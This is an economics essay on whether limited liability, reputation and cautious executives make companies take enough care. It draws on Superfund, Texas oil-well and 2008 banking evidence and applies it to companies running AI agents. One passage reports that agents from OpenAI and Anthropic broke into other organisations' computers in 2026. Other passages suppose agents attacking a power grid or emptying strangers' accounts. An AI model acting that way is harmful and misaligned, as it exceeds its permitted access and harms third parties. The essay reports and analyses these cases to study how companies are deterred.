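A government can need an industry without needing every company in it. It could close one careless operator while its clients moved to competitors, much as Waymo kept running driverless taxis after Cruise had to stop. A threat to close a small operator is therefore more credible than a threat to shut down AI altogether, provided the regulator has the legal power to act against one company.

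## Do companies take less care when their liability is limited further?

Courts and legislatures sometimes change how much of the cost of an accident a company can avoid, so economists can test whether companies then change how much care they take. If cautious executives and the fear of regulators and lost customers fully offset limited liability, these changes would hardly matter. The best evidence comes from American industrial waste and Texas oil wells. In both cases companies took less care when they could avoid more of the cost, as the judgment-proof model predicts, although the effects were far from total.

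### Why a change in the law is a good test

Companies choose their own legal structure, and a reckless one may choose the structure that protects it most. Comparing protected companies with unprotected ones therefore reveals little about the effect of the protection. A court ruling provides what economists call a natural experiment, because it changes the limit for some companies but not others, regardless of how reckless they are. If only the affected companies then change their behaviour, the ruling is the likely cause.

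Suppose a parent company owns a chemical subsidiary worth $20 million. Each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a leak that would cost $100 million to clean up, and better tanks costing $300,000 a year would halve that chance. If the parent must pay whatever the subsidiary cannot, the tanks reduce its expected losses by $500,000 a year, so it pays for them. If a court then rules that the parent does not have to cover the shortfall, the most it can lose is the $20 million subsidiary. The tanks now reduce its expected losses by only $100,000 a year, which is less than they cost, so the parent stops paying for them.

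A leak might also damage the parent's reputation. If the parent would lose $50 million of business, the tanks would be worth $350,000 a year to it even after the ruling, and it would keep them. If it would lose only $10 million, they would be worth $150,000 a year and it would give them up. A parent that gives up the tanks therefore shows that its private costs from a leak are below $40 million, but they may not be zero.

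Either result of this test can be misleading. A company might change nothing only because no safeguard cost an amount between its old and new liability limits. And a company that cuts its safety spending may have been spending too much before, so the cut doesn't prove that it now takes too little care.

### When parent companies stopped paying for their subsidiaries' waste

Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of an old landfill at Love Canal in Niagara Falls. The law makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. Cleaning up a site on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, and some clean-ups cost far more. Lyondell Chemical faced a claim of $4.8 billion, but it filed for bankruptcy and the government recovered only a fraction of that amount.

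The law didn't say when a parent company counted as an operator of its subsidiary's plant, and federal courts in different regions disagreed. In some regions a parent could owe the clean-up costs if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Elsewhere it owed them only in unusual cases, such as when it had used the subsidiary to commit fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent has to pay only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself. It can choose the subsidiary's directors and approve its budget without becoming liable.

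In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The companies had an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each, and about half of the plants were in regions where the ruling gave parents new protection. The main tests compared these plants with the same parent's plants in regions where parents already had that protection. For instance, a company with plants in California and Texas gained protection only for the Californian plant.

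This comparison is especially useful for testing the sceptic's argument because both plants had the same parent company, brand and executives. The table shows how the affected plants changed relative to the others in the five years after the ruling.

| Outcome | Change after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Toxic waste released into the ground | Up 5–9% |
| The same, where the parent was publicly traded | Up about 17% |
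| Chance of improving a production process to reduce waste | Down 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, against an average of 5% |
| Chance of improving maintenance, record keeping and similar practices | No clear change |
| Output and number of employees | No clear change |
| Chance that the subsidiary had a high-risk credit score | Up about 1 percentage point, against an average of 4.3% |

Some of the other results make a coincidence, such as a change in the local economy, a less likely explanation. Plants with no parent company, which gained nothing from the ruling, did not release more waste. Releases into air and water also didn't clearly change, which fits because the Superfund law mainly covers pollution of the ground. Investors also seem to have valued the protection. Around the time the Supreme Court heard the case, shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by roughly 1% more than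 those of other parents, though they did not move when the Court announced its decision.

### Less care or more production?

Akey and Appel found no sign that companies polluted more because they produced more, which would be a change in activity and not in care. Plants made about as much as before with about as many workers, but they invested less in cleaner equipment. One example of this kind of investment is a battery manufacturer's upgrade to its conveyor system, which prevented blockages and the loss of cobalt through contamination. Such equipment has a high upfront cost and little to do with a plant's daily output. Closures of weak firms don't explain the result either, since closures were rare and did not clearly increase.

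The estimate for waste is less reliable than the estimate for equipment. Nearly 85% of the records showed no waste released into the ground. Zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On this scale, a plant that goes from nothing to 100 pounds counts about as much as one that goes from 100 pounds to 10,000. The estimate therefore depends more on how many plants increased their releases than on how much extra waste went into the ground.

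Poisson regression, a common alternative, gives more weight to the plants that release the most. When other economists used it to repeat one of the simpler tests on the same data, the estimate became a 5% fall, with a plausible range from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter. That range includes both the original estimate and no effect.

*Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (Capponi and Qu, 2025) shows that Poisson regression can itself be a poor choice for data with many zeros, and that the best method varies by dataset. Its examples include corporate defaults and patents but not toxic waste, so it doesn't settle which estimate is better here. Akey and Appel got similar results when they added 1,000 pounds, rather than one pound, to every figure.

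The finding about equipment avoids this problem, because a plant either reported an improvement or it didn't. In the year before the ruling, the affected plants, whose parent companies could still be made to pay, reported process improvements for 7.7% of their chemicals, compared with 6.1% at the other plants. After the ruling, that gap shrank or disappeared. This is fairly strong evidence that limited liability reduces care, even if the effect on total pollution is unclear.

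The size of the fall also partly supports the sceptic's view, because most of the effort to reduce waste continued and plants kept up their maintenance and record keeping. Part of the reason is that a subsidiary still had to pay until its own assets ran out. A separate law also governed how working plants disposed of waste, and regulators could order them to clean up. The study cannot show how much of the remaining care came from those laws and how much from reputation or cautious managers.

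### Which companies cut back most

Akey and Appel found that the effect on waste was almost three times as large where the parent was publicly traded. The sceptic, by contrast, would expect the smallest response from large public companies, because they have well-known names and professional managers.

Public companies also tend to have more diversified shareholders and to pay executives more in shares and options. Pay seems to have mattered, because waste rose and investment in cleaner processes fell at companies whose executives gained a lot from a more volatile share price. Neither changed clearly where executives gained little. Gormley and colleagues found a similar pattern after the government listed new cancer-causing chemicals, though they measured financial rather than physical outcomes.

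How strongly executives' wealth depended on the share price itself made little difference. Even if large stakes make executives more cautious, the ruling had removed much of what they had to be cautious about. An executive with all her money in the parent company fears losses that reach the parent. Once only the subsidiary is liable, she has no more reason than a diversified shareholder to pay for better tanks.

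For the same reason, the study is a weak test of what an executive would do if her whole company were at risk. A more direct test would change what managers themselves could lose. Akey and Appel cite research on this by Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, who studied the personal liability of New England bankers between 1867 and 1880.

Reputation may also have given these companies little reason to take care even before their liability was limited further. Chemical and metal manufacturers made up almost half of the sample, and polluters generally lose little beyond their legal penalties. The result shows that reputation did not make up for the reduced liability in these industries, but a company whose customers could be the next victims might respond less to such a limit.

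The increase in waste depended most on financial weakness. It came entirely from subsidiaries with below-average records of paying their bills. It was about three times as large where the parent was closer to financial distress, and it was clear only among parents that already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the affected and unaffected plants within these smaller groups differed in other ways.

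There are two plausible reasons why weak companies would cut back more. Limited liability matters only if a company might be unable to pay, which is more likely for a weak one. A company short of cash may also postpone new equipment because wages are due this month and a clean-up might be twenty years away. Trout treats tight budgets and the struggle to survive as a separate cause of poor care, and a company fighting bankruptcy could neglect safety for this reason even if its owners had unlimited liability. But the ruling made neglect cheaper without reducing any company's cash, and the companies most in need of cash seem to have used the chance to save money.

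### When Texas oil producers had to buy insurance

The Bestfoods ruling loosened liability, while a 2001 Texas law tightened it. According to the American Economic Association, the law required oil and gas companies to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Insurers based each premium on the company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

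Many of the companies were tiny. UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation* notes that small firms, often with only one or a few wells each, run many oil wells. A poorly maintained well can contaminate groundwater, and a company with one well may have almost no assets to pay for the damage.

Suppose such a company has $200,000 in assets and a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing $2 million of contamination. Maintenance costing $10,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 in 200. Without insurance, the maintenance saves the owner an average of only $3,000 a year, so he skips it. If he has to insure the other $1.8 million at a price equal to the expected loss, the maintenance also cuts his premium by $27,000 a year, so he pays for it.

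With insurance, an owner can also find that a well is not worth running. Even with proper maintenance, this owner would pay $10,000 for the work and a $9,000 premium. If the well earns $15,000 a year before those costs, he will close or sell it. Closing it would also be right for society, because the maintenance and the remaining expected damage cost more than the well earns.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) compared how small and large companies reacted to the law and found evidence of both responses. Small companies' environmental records improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Some high-cost production stopped, and its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

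The Texas result, unlike the Bestfoods result, therefore combines changes in care and output with the replacement of weak firms. If the most careless small companies close, the average record of small companies improves even if the survivors take no more care than before. Some sound companies may leave too, because insurance costs more than the expected damage. People living near the wells benefit from a lower risk whatever the cause, but only a change at the surviving companies shows that the same owners become more careful when they have more to lose.

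These companies also had few of the checks the sceptic relies on. Oil from one well sells for much the same price as oil from another, so a careless producer has no brand to lose. Many small producers presumably had an undiversified executive, since the owner of a one-well company often runs it himself. But a cautious owner can keep his savings outside the company, where limited liability protects them. If he has little money in the well, the fear of losing it gives him little reason to protect his neighbours.

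The larger companies' better records show that bigger companies can be more careful without a special law, but they don't show whether reputation is the reason. A bigger company usually has more of a reputation, but it also has more assets that a court can take, so the judgment-proof model predicts the same difference.

### Moving the danger to a smaller company

A large company can escape some of this discipline by having a smaller one hold the liability. According to Akey and Appel, Ringleb and Wiggins argued in 1990 that the risk of very large liabilities gives companies a reason to split off stages of their business.

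Oil wells show how such a transfer can leave the public worse off. When a well runs dry, its owner is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't leak. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that American wells change hands often, especially low-revenue wells, which are particularly likely to go to companies with lower revenue. Wells that had changed hands later produced about as much as others, but their owners were less likely to plug them. The United States now has an estimated 2.1 million unplugged abandoned wells.

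A large company may sell an old well simply because it can't run the well at a profit and a small company with low overheads can. But the lower chance of plugging is what we would expect if small companies buy old wells partly because they may never pay to close them. In that case, a large seller can honestly report a good safety record while a company with less to lose takes over its worst sites.

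Setting up a subsidiary can have the same effect without a sale. Akey and Appel cite an estimate that the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index had over 50,000 American subsidiaries, an average of more than 30 each. Most of these subsidiaries have nothing to do with avoiding liability, but a company that wanted to separate a dangerous activity from its other assets would be using a familiar method.

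### Small and large operators of AI agents

Small operators of AI agents have much in common with the Texas producers. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs agents that make payments for its clients. Each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that the agents will cause $20 million of losses to strangers, and a human approval step costing $30,000 a year would cut that to 1 in 1,000. The step would save strangers an average of $80,000 a year, but it is worth only $4,000 a year to the owners because they can lose at most $1 million. An operator worth $50 billion would have to cover the whole loss, so it would pay for the step even if it had no reputation to protect and no cautious managers.

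For operators with little capital, the problem begins with fairly ordinary accidents. A $20 million accident is twenty times what the start-up owns, though it is not a catastrophe by most standards. A requirement to insure, like the one in Texas, could lead some of these operators to add the approval step and others to stop running such agents. Larger operators might then take over much of the work.

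Size alone would not make a large operator safe, because the operator could put its agents in a subsidiary. Suppose the $2 billion company in the running example moves its agents into a subsidiary worth $50 million, and the courts respect the separation. The $100 billion disaster would then cost the parent's owners only $50 million, so the safeguard's value to them would fall from $180,000 a year to $4,500.

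The effect on the executive with 80% of her wealth in the company would be even greater. The disaster would cost her about $1 million instead of $40 million. With a relative risk aversion of 3, the most she would approve spending on the safeguard would fall from $2.7 million a year to about $4,600. Changing the company's legal structure would remove nearly all the protection her caution had given strangers, even though her risk aversion and shareholding would not change.

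This change could weaken the effect of reputation less than the effect of her caution. Clients would probably know who owned the subsidiary, and some would blame the parent for an accident. A large client could also refuse to sign unless the parent guaranteed to pay for damage. But such a guarantee would normally cover only the client's own losses, so a stranger whose bank account the agents had emptied could still claim only against the subsidiary.

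The comparison with AI agents is less certain for disasters than for ordinary accidents. Factories release waste every year, and American law makes them report how much, so economists could see a small change within five years. If an operator dropped a safeguard against a 1 in 10,000 disaster, the same kind of study would almost certainly find no change in the harm the operator caused. Researchers would have to study the safeguards themselves, as Akey and Appel did when they counted improvements to equipment, but operators of AI agents have no comparable public register for recording them.

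## What becomes of these checks when a disaster is very rare and larger than the company?

Studies of past accidents reveal little about a disaster that may never have happened, so the answer depends more on theory and on evidence from companies that collapsed. Both suggest that reputation and cautious managers restrain firms least when the possible harm is greatest.

### Why a ruined brand stops mattering

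The value of a company's brand is part of the value of the firm, so the owners can't lose it again once damages have taken the whole firm. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion, and any accident would drive away customers who account for $600 million of that. If the damages came to $1 billion, the owners would lose $1.6 billion, and reputation would supply more than a third of their incentive to take care. If the damages came to $1.8 billion, losing those customers would cost the owners only another $200 million, because that is all they would have left. If the damages reached $2 billion, losing customers would add nothing to the owners' loss.

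After the $100 billion disaster, the owners would lose everything whether the company was worth $2 billion or $1.4 billion. The victims would bear the $600 million loss, because they would share whatever the company was worth. The same reasoning applies if a regulator takes away the company's licence after the disaster.

The executive's loss is also capped. With 80% of her wealth in the company and a relative risk aversion of 3, she would approve up to $2.7 million a year for the safeguard, no matter how much the disaster would harm strangers. The owners would pay up to $180,000. The table compares these fixed amounts with the safeguard's value to society.

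| Harm in the disaster | Yearly value of the safeguard to society | Share the owners would pay | Share the executive would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $180,000 | 100% | 1,500% |
| $30 billion | $2.7 million | 7% | 100% |
| $100 billion | $9 million | 2% | 30% |
| $1 trillion | $90 million | 0.2% | 3% |

Her caution offsets limited liability until the harm reaches fifteen times the company's value, which supports the sceptic's case. But the typical manager described by Gormley and colleagues would approve only about $270,000. That manager's caution matches society's interest when the harm is $3 billion and is too weak when the harm is larger.

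She might also dread killing people, regardless of what she would lose herself. To approve $9 million a year, she would have to weigh the $100 billion disaster as heavily as a risk-neutral person would weigh a personal loss of $2 billion. Financial ruin accounts for $600 million of that, so guilt, disgrace and the fear of prison would have to make up the other $1.4 billion. Guilt may grow with the number of victims, but the studies of executives' pay and shareholdings don't measure guilt.

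Diversified owners could lose more than the formula implies, because a large enough disaster would also damage their other companies. If a third of the $100 billion harm fell on other listed companies, a fund that owned the same share of every company would lose almost 17 times as much through them as through the operator. Such a fund should want the safeguard, but to get it, the fund would have to know about the danger and press the operator's managers, whose pay depends on the operator's shares. Many start-ups are also owned mainly by founders and a few early investors, who may own little stock in other listed companies.

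### Too careful with one accident and too careless with another

When a possible harm is well below the company's value, damages and lost reputation together can make the company too careful. Suppose its agents have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying $100 million worth of customers' records. The company would owe the full $100 million and might lose another $500 million of business. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year but save the owners $300,000. Much of the lost business would go to rivals, so that part would not be a loss to society.

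The executive would approve spending even more on the safeguard. A $600 million loss would cost her $12 million, which she weighs as if it were about $18 million, so she would approve up to about $460,000 a year, nine times what the safeguard is worth to society.

A company can therefore be too careful with its customers' records and too careless about a power grid whose owner is not a customer. Its agents' asking permission before every small change to a client's files is little evidence of how well it guards against a catastrophe. Work on the files may even leave its safety staff less time to prevent one.

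Low assets can also make care cheaper, as Trout explains, citing the economist Randolph Beard. If an accident would take everything a company has, the money it has already spent on prevention would otherwise have gone to the victims. In theory, this could lead the company to spend too much on prevention. But the discount depends on the chance of an accident. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a $1 million safeguard effectively costs the owners about $100 less.

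### The wish to stay in business

Insolvency may cost owners more than Shavell's model assumes. In his model, an injurer loses only its current assets, but the owners of a bankrupt company also lose its future profits. Trout describes a 2017 model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric that includes this loss, which gives a company a reason to avoid bankruptcy.

Suppose the $2 billion company has $500 million of net assets, and its expected future profits account for the other $1.5 billion. If the owners could lose only the assets, the safeguard would be worth $45,000 a year to them. Because they could also lose the future profits, it is worth $180,000 a year.

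The survival motive can also make a company too careful. An accident that did $600 million of harm would leave the company with a bill larger than its net assets. If nobody would lend it the difference, its creditors might take it over, and the owners would lose $2 billion, more than the harm done. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, care can rise above the efficient level when accidents are the main threat to a company's survival.

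In the running example of a $100 billion disaster, the firm's value already includes the future profits its owners want to protect. Those profits raise the most the owners can lose from $500 million to $2 billion, which is still only 2% of the harm.

Banking provides the best-known evidence that valuable companies guard their survival. American deposit insurance repaid depositors when a bank failed, but charged banks a fixed rate however risky they were. This gave banks a reason to gamble, yet the system worked well for most of its first fifty years. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tried to explain why serious problems appeared only in the early 1980s. He hypothesized that a bank's charter, its licence to do business, had been valuable while competition was weak. As competition grew, he suggested, charters lost value, and banks chose riskier assets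 and held less capital. He tested this in an earlier version, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986.

A hypothetical bank has $100 million of its owners' money and a charter worth $200 million, and the owners would lose both if it failed. A risky set of loans has an 80% chance of earning an extra $60 million and a 20% chance of ruining the bank. The owners' expected gain is $48 million and their expected loss is $60 million, so they refuse. If competition cuts the charter's value to $50 million, the expected loss falls to $30 million, and they accept.

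More recently, *Bank Risk Taking* similarly finds that banks with more power over the deposit market take significantly less credit risk. But *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which competition can also make banks choose safer loans, because thinner profits bring them closer to failure. Competition still makes banks less stable overall in that model, because the thinner profits reduce stability more than the safer loans increase it.

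If Keeley was right, a company that runs AI agents is likely to become less careful as competition reduces its expected profits, even before a rival threatens to put it out of business.

### When falling behind is the likelier way to fail

Most companies that fail do so because they earn too little, not because they cause an accident. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, spending on care makes this kind of failure more likely, so the desire to survive gives a company a reason to spend less on care. When low earnings are the main threat to its survival, the company takes even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts.

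The rarer the disaster, the more easily a concern for survival can lead owners to reject a safeguard against it. The safeguard in the running example lowers the yearly chance of ruin by 9 in 100,000. Suppose the company also has a 5% chance each year of losing so much business to rivals that it closes. If the safeguard slows the company's agents enough to raise that chance to 5.01%, it adds 10 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of closing. The company would then be more likely to survive without the safeguard, and owners who cared only about survival would refuse it even if it were free.

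The argument is weaker when customers value safety. Trout points out that Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, where taking care only adds to a firm's costs, whereas a safer product may sell better. A safeguard that protects only people who aren't customers doesn't increase sales in this way.

Trout cites studies of airlines and workplaces in which companies with low profit margins had worse safety records. This fits the model, but companies short of cash might neglect safety for other reasons too. The model is less reliable for a company whose future depends on one new product, because it assumes that profits cluster around a single likely level. More assets could make such a company either more or less careful.

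Evans and Gilpatric and Trout also disagree about the remedy. Evans and Gilpatric would require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout prefers compulsory insurance, because he thinks an asset minimum would bring a company closer to closing, which could strengthen its incentive to cut corners.

### Risks that seem too small to matter

The executive in the example knows the risk is 1 in 10,000, but a real executive would have to guess, and people are bad at thinking about chances this small. Trout draws on work by Howard Kunreuther and others showing that people often fail to insure against rare, severe losses. Some treat a tiny probability as zero, some know the average risk but believe their own is lower, and some judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example.

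Most of this research concerns consumers, but Trout reports that studies of managers find the same biases. Older companies in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage these risks better, but that doesn't help a new industry that hasn't had one yet.

Optimism can cancel the effect of a strong aversion to risk. If the executive thinks her agents are ten times safer than they are, the most she will approve for the safeguard falls from $2.7 million a year to $270,000. If she is certain the disaster won't happen, she will approve nothing, even with her whole fortune at stake.

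People also sometimes give very small probabilities far too much weight, especially when they are worried about the event or can easily picture it. An executive who had just read about a rogue agent might spend too much on preventing a similar incident. This could help if the next disaster had the same cause, but she might neglect a less dramatic fault that was more likely to cause one.

### Why good years reward carelessness

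Managers also tend to leave before a rare disaster happens. Trout quotes John Downer, who argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that people who hold their jobs for a few years and answer to investors every quarter are badly placed to prevent very rare accidents.

Short tenure matters most when a company must pay for safety long before it gets the benefit. If the company pays each year for that year's protection, an executive who quits after five years avoids the later costs as well as the later risk. But suppose the safeguard costs $20 million at the start, works for twenty years and, ignoring interest, is worth $180 million to society. An executive who expected to keep her job and her shares throughout would spend up to $54 million on it. One who planned to quit and sell her shares after five years would spend only up to $13.5 million, so she would leave it to her successor.

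Bonuses can have the same effect on an executive who stays. Her 2% share of the cost of a $1 million yearly safeguard is $20,000, and the protection is worth $54,000 to her. If she also receives a cash bonus of 5% of each year's profit, the safeguard cuts her bonus by $50,000, which brings her total cost to $70,000, so she turns it down.

Good results may then persuade everyone that she was right. If a hundred companies skip the safeguard for ten years, each saves $10 million, and there is about a 90% chance that none of them has the disaster. If none does, a board comparing them with more careful companies would see higher profits and no difference in safety. It might well promote the executives who saved the money, even though no one intends to reward carelessness.

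### When nothing goes wrong first

Small accidents can correct this impression if they have the same causes as the disaster. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) proposes that when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts order it to pay punitive damages, an extra sum that reflects the larger risk. This would make up for the damages that no company could pay after a catastrophe.

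In the running example, $98 billion of the harm would go unpaid, an average of $9.8 million a year at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose a related small accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. Punitive damages of $980 million per accident would make the company bear that unpaid cost, and it could afford them. If the chance of the small accident were only 1 in 1,000, the court would have to charge $9.8 billion, almost five times what the company is worth.

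Weil accepts that his proposal fails when such warnings are unlikely. The other checks have the same weakness, because customers, regulators and insurers also learn from accidents. Nuclear utilities, for example, began inspecting one another's plants only after Three Mile Island.

The threat of lawsuits may discourage a company from looking for dangers before anything goes wrong. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks. A memo warning that an AI agent might attack a power grid could save lives if the company acted on it, but it could also become a victim's best evidence in court. Ramakrishnan broadly defends negligence law but concludes that regulators or independent experts must check that developers are looking for these risks.

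### The bank executives who lost fortunes

Before 2008, many heads of American banks had much of their wealth in the banks they ran. If a large personal stake makes executives guard against failure, these banks should have been among the safer ones.

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 large banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6 million, more than eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held about $1.06 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $912 million.

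Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse in the crisis. Their shares returned 9.6 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008 for each standard deviation increase in the stake. The result was similar without the investment banks, so it doesn't depend on Bear Stearns and Lehman. But share returns were clearly related only to the dollar value of the stake, not to the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned.

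The chief executives did not foresee the crisis. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares in 2007 and 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had hedged against a fall. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders, and that those risks turned out badly.

They also found that banks with a lower market value relative to book value in 2006 did worse in the crisis. They suggest this may be because banks with less valuable franchises took more risk, which would fit Keeley's argument about charters.

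Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, object that it is incomplete to count only the losses in 2008. They added up what the top five executives at each firm, Bear Stearns and Lehman, had received since 2000, excluding salaries. The table gives their estimates in 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings in 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
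| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net cash from selling shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of what remained after the collapse | $29 million | None |
| Gain over the whole period | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who kept their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while the executives as a group made a large net gain. The executives did not have to repay bonuses when the profits behind them disappeared. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that executives who sold shares every year had reason to improve short-term results, even if this raised the risk of a large loss later.

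Of the two chief executives, Fuld gained much more. He received $523 million over the eight years, compared with the $301 million his holdings were worth at the start. Cayne received $388 million, and his holdings had been worth $360 million. His gain was small because he had kept about twice as many shares as he sold, and it was far less than the $900 million his shares had lost since their peak.

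In *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, Sanjai Bhagat and Brian Bolton studied 14 of the largest American financial companies and largely agreed with Bebchuk and colleagues. They found that executives were 30 times more likely to sell their bank's shares than to buy them, according to *Another CEO scandal* in Maclean's. This is weak evidence that the executives expected trouble, because people who receive shares as pay have little need to buy more.

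The main disagreement is about which year to measure the executives' gains and losses from. They lost fortunes compared with 2006, though most of them did well compared with 2000. Money they had already taken out was safe whatever they did next, but it could still affect their decisions by making ruin less painful.

This effect could be large. The executive in the running example has $40 million in the company and $10 million outside it, and she would approve up to $2.7 million a year for the safeguard. If earlier bonuses and share sales had left her with $50 million outside instead, the disaster would still cost her $40 million, but she would remain rich. She would then approve at most about $450,000 a year.

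Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't expect the collapse, since they would otherwise have sold all their shares, and that they may simply have failed to recognise the risks. In that case, their large stakes didn't help them see the danger. Or the money they had already taken out may have made them bolder, in which case the size of their stakes is a poor measure of how much they feared failure. Either explanation weakens the argument that large stakes make managers cautious. The banks might have taken even more risk if their executives had owned no shares, but Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign of this.

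### How far banks resemble other companies

Banks had stronger reasons to gamble than most companies do. On average, the owners' money funded only about 7% of the assets of the banks that Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied, so a fall of that size in the assets' value could wipe the owners out. Ordinary lenders would charge a bank more as it took more risk, but insured depositors and lenders who expect a government rescue have little reason to. Shareholders could therefore gain from risks that fell partly on the public, and an executive with a large stake would gain with them.

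Fahlenbrach and Stulz cite evidence that deposit insurance affected executives' pay. After deregulation, banks tied chief executives' pay more closely to results, especially banks with little capital. The researchers who found this thought that banks with little capital were encouraging risks that the deposit insurer would help to pay for.

The hope of a rescue can also reduce an executive's fear of failure. In the running example, expecting a government rescue that left the executive with a quarter of her shares would weaken her caution as much as $10 million of guaranteed severance pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that large stakes were no more strongly linked to poor results at the 54 banks that received rescue money than at the others. But they compared banks by whether they received help, and a bank's earlier decisions would have depended on whether it expected help.

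For these reasons, the banks' record may be too harsh a test of executives at a company with little debt and no prospect of a rescue. But such a company can still shift risk onto people who don't charge for it. Strangers whom its agents might harm bear that risk much as a deposit insurer does, except that the company pays them no premium.

Bank executives also had an easier risk to judge. Financial crises happen far more often than once in 10,000 years, and the executives knew of the Great Depression. They had decades of data on bad loans and regulators who examined their books, but many still misjudged the danger. An executive who runs AI agents would have much less evidence for judging a disaster that had never happened.

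## Have these checks restrained companies that build and run AI agents?

In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of several other organisations. The two companies' behaviour before and after these break-ins is an early but partial test of whether reputation, cautious managers and fear of regulators restrain such companies. The test is partial because the reported damage was far less than either company was worth, so limited liability gave the owners little protection from these accidents.

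### Which developers could pay for a disaster?

In 2025, Trout asked which leading AI developers could survive a sudden $20 billion bill. He chose that figure because it was roughly the most insurers could cover for one company, not because he expected a disaster to cost that much.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought the bill could well bankrupt many of the start-ups, whose values ran from about $1 billion for Imbue to about $60 billion for Anthropic. Much of what a start-up owns is software and know-how, which are hard to sell in bankruptcy. Its staff can also leave for a rival, because California doesn't enforce noncompete clauses.

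OpenAI was harder to judge. Investors valued it at $300 billion in March 2025, but it was losing billions of dollars a year and probably didn't have $20 billion in cash. Investors might have lent it the money, or they might have rushed to sell and pushed it into bankruptcy.

xAI had little revenue, but Trout thought it safer than the other start-ups, partly because Elon Musk backed it with a fortune of about $374 billion. Limited liability means that Musk would not owe the bill himself. He would have reason to pay it only if that saved a stake worth more than the payment. Rescuing an $80 billion company from a $20 billion bill could make sense for its owners, but rescuing it from a $100 billion bill would not.

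Trout concluded that the race for customers and the temptation to leave safety research to rivals, among other problems, were stronger reasons to expect too little care from the largest developers than the risk that they couldn't pay damages. This surprised him, because he and Weil had both previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. Weil would have insurance pay only after a developer's own assets had run out, so that the developer still had its own money at risk.

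The conclusion depends partly on the $20 billion figure. A $100 billion disaster would have cost more than Anthropic was worth at the time, and a $1 trillion disaster more than three times what OpenAI was worth.

Liability has problems even when a company can pay damages. Ramakrishnan calls liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse. It gives developers an incentive not to look for dangers, and that incentive could be stronger at a rich company, because a damaging memo can cost the owners of a trillion-dollar company far more in court than the owners of a start-up with almost no assets.

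### When a developer is worth a trillion dollars

Anthropic and OpenAI have grown a great deal since Trout's test. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) describes a deal that valued OpenAI at more than four times its March 2025 level. Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue.

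The table shows how much of a safeguard's value to society goes to the company's owners, assuming courts would make the company pay for as much of the harm as it could afford.

| Harm in the disaster | Company worth $2 billion | Company worth $1.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 10% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 2% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 100% |
| $10 trillion | 0.02% | 11% |

For the $100 billion disaster in the running example, the owners of either developer would have the right incentive even if they didn't care about reputation. But the limit on their losses does matter for much larger disasters, and Anthropic itself warns investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity as a whole.

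A developer with a lot to lose may still be unable to compensate its victims. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It expected about $79.4 billion from its public share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and raised another $26 billion from other technology companies. It could probably have paid $100 billion in compensation if its customers had stayed. But it had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing power and buildings to house it.

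Suppose a disaster drove away so many customers that Anthropic went bankrupt with $200 billion left. If it owed victims $100 billion and suppliers $800 billion, and paid everyone the same fraction of their claims, the victims would get about $22 billion. Suppliers might rent the computing power to someone else, which would reduce their claims and leave more for the victims. However little the victims recovered, the owners would have lost far more than the harm done, so they would have had a strong reason to prevent the disaster.

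A small operator has neither the cash to pay for a disaster nor a valuable business to lose in one. A trillion-dollar developer's caution is therefore weak evidence that a start-up with $1 million in the bank will be careful when it rents and runs the developer's model.

### What Anthropic told its investors

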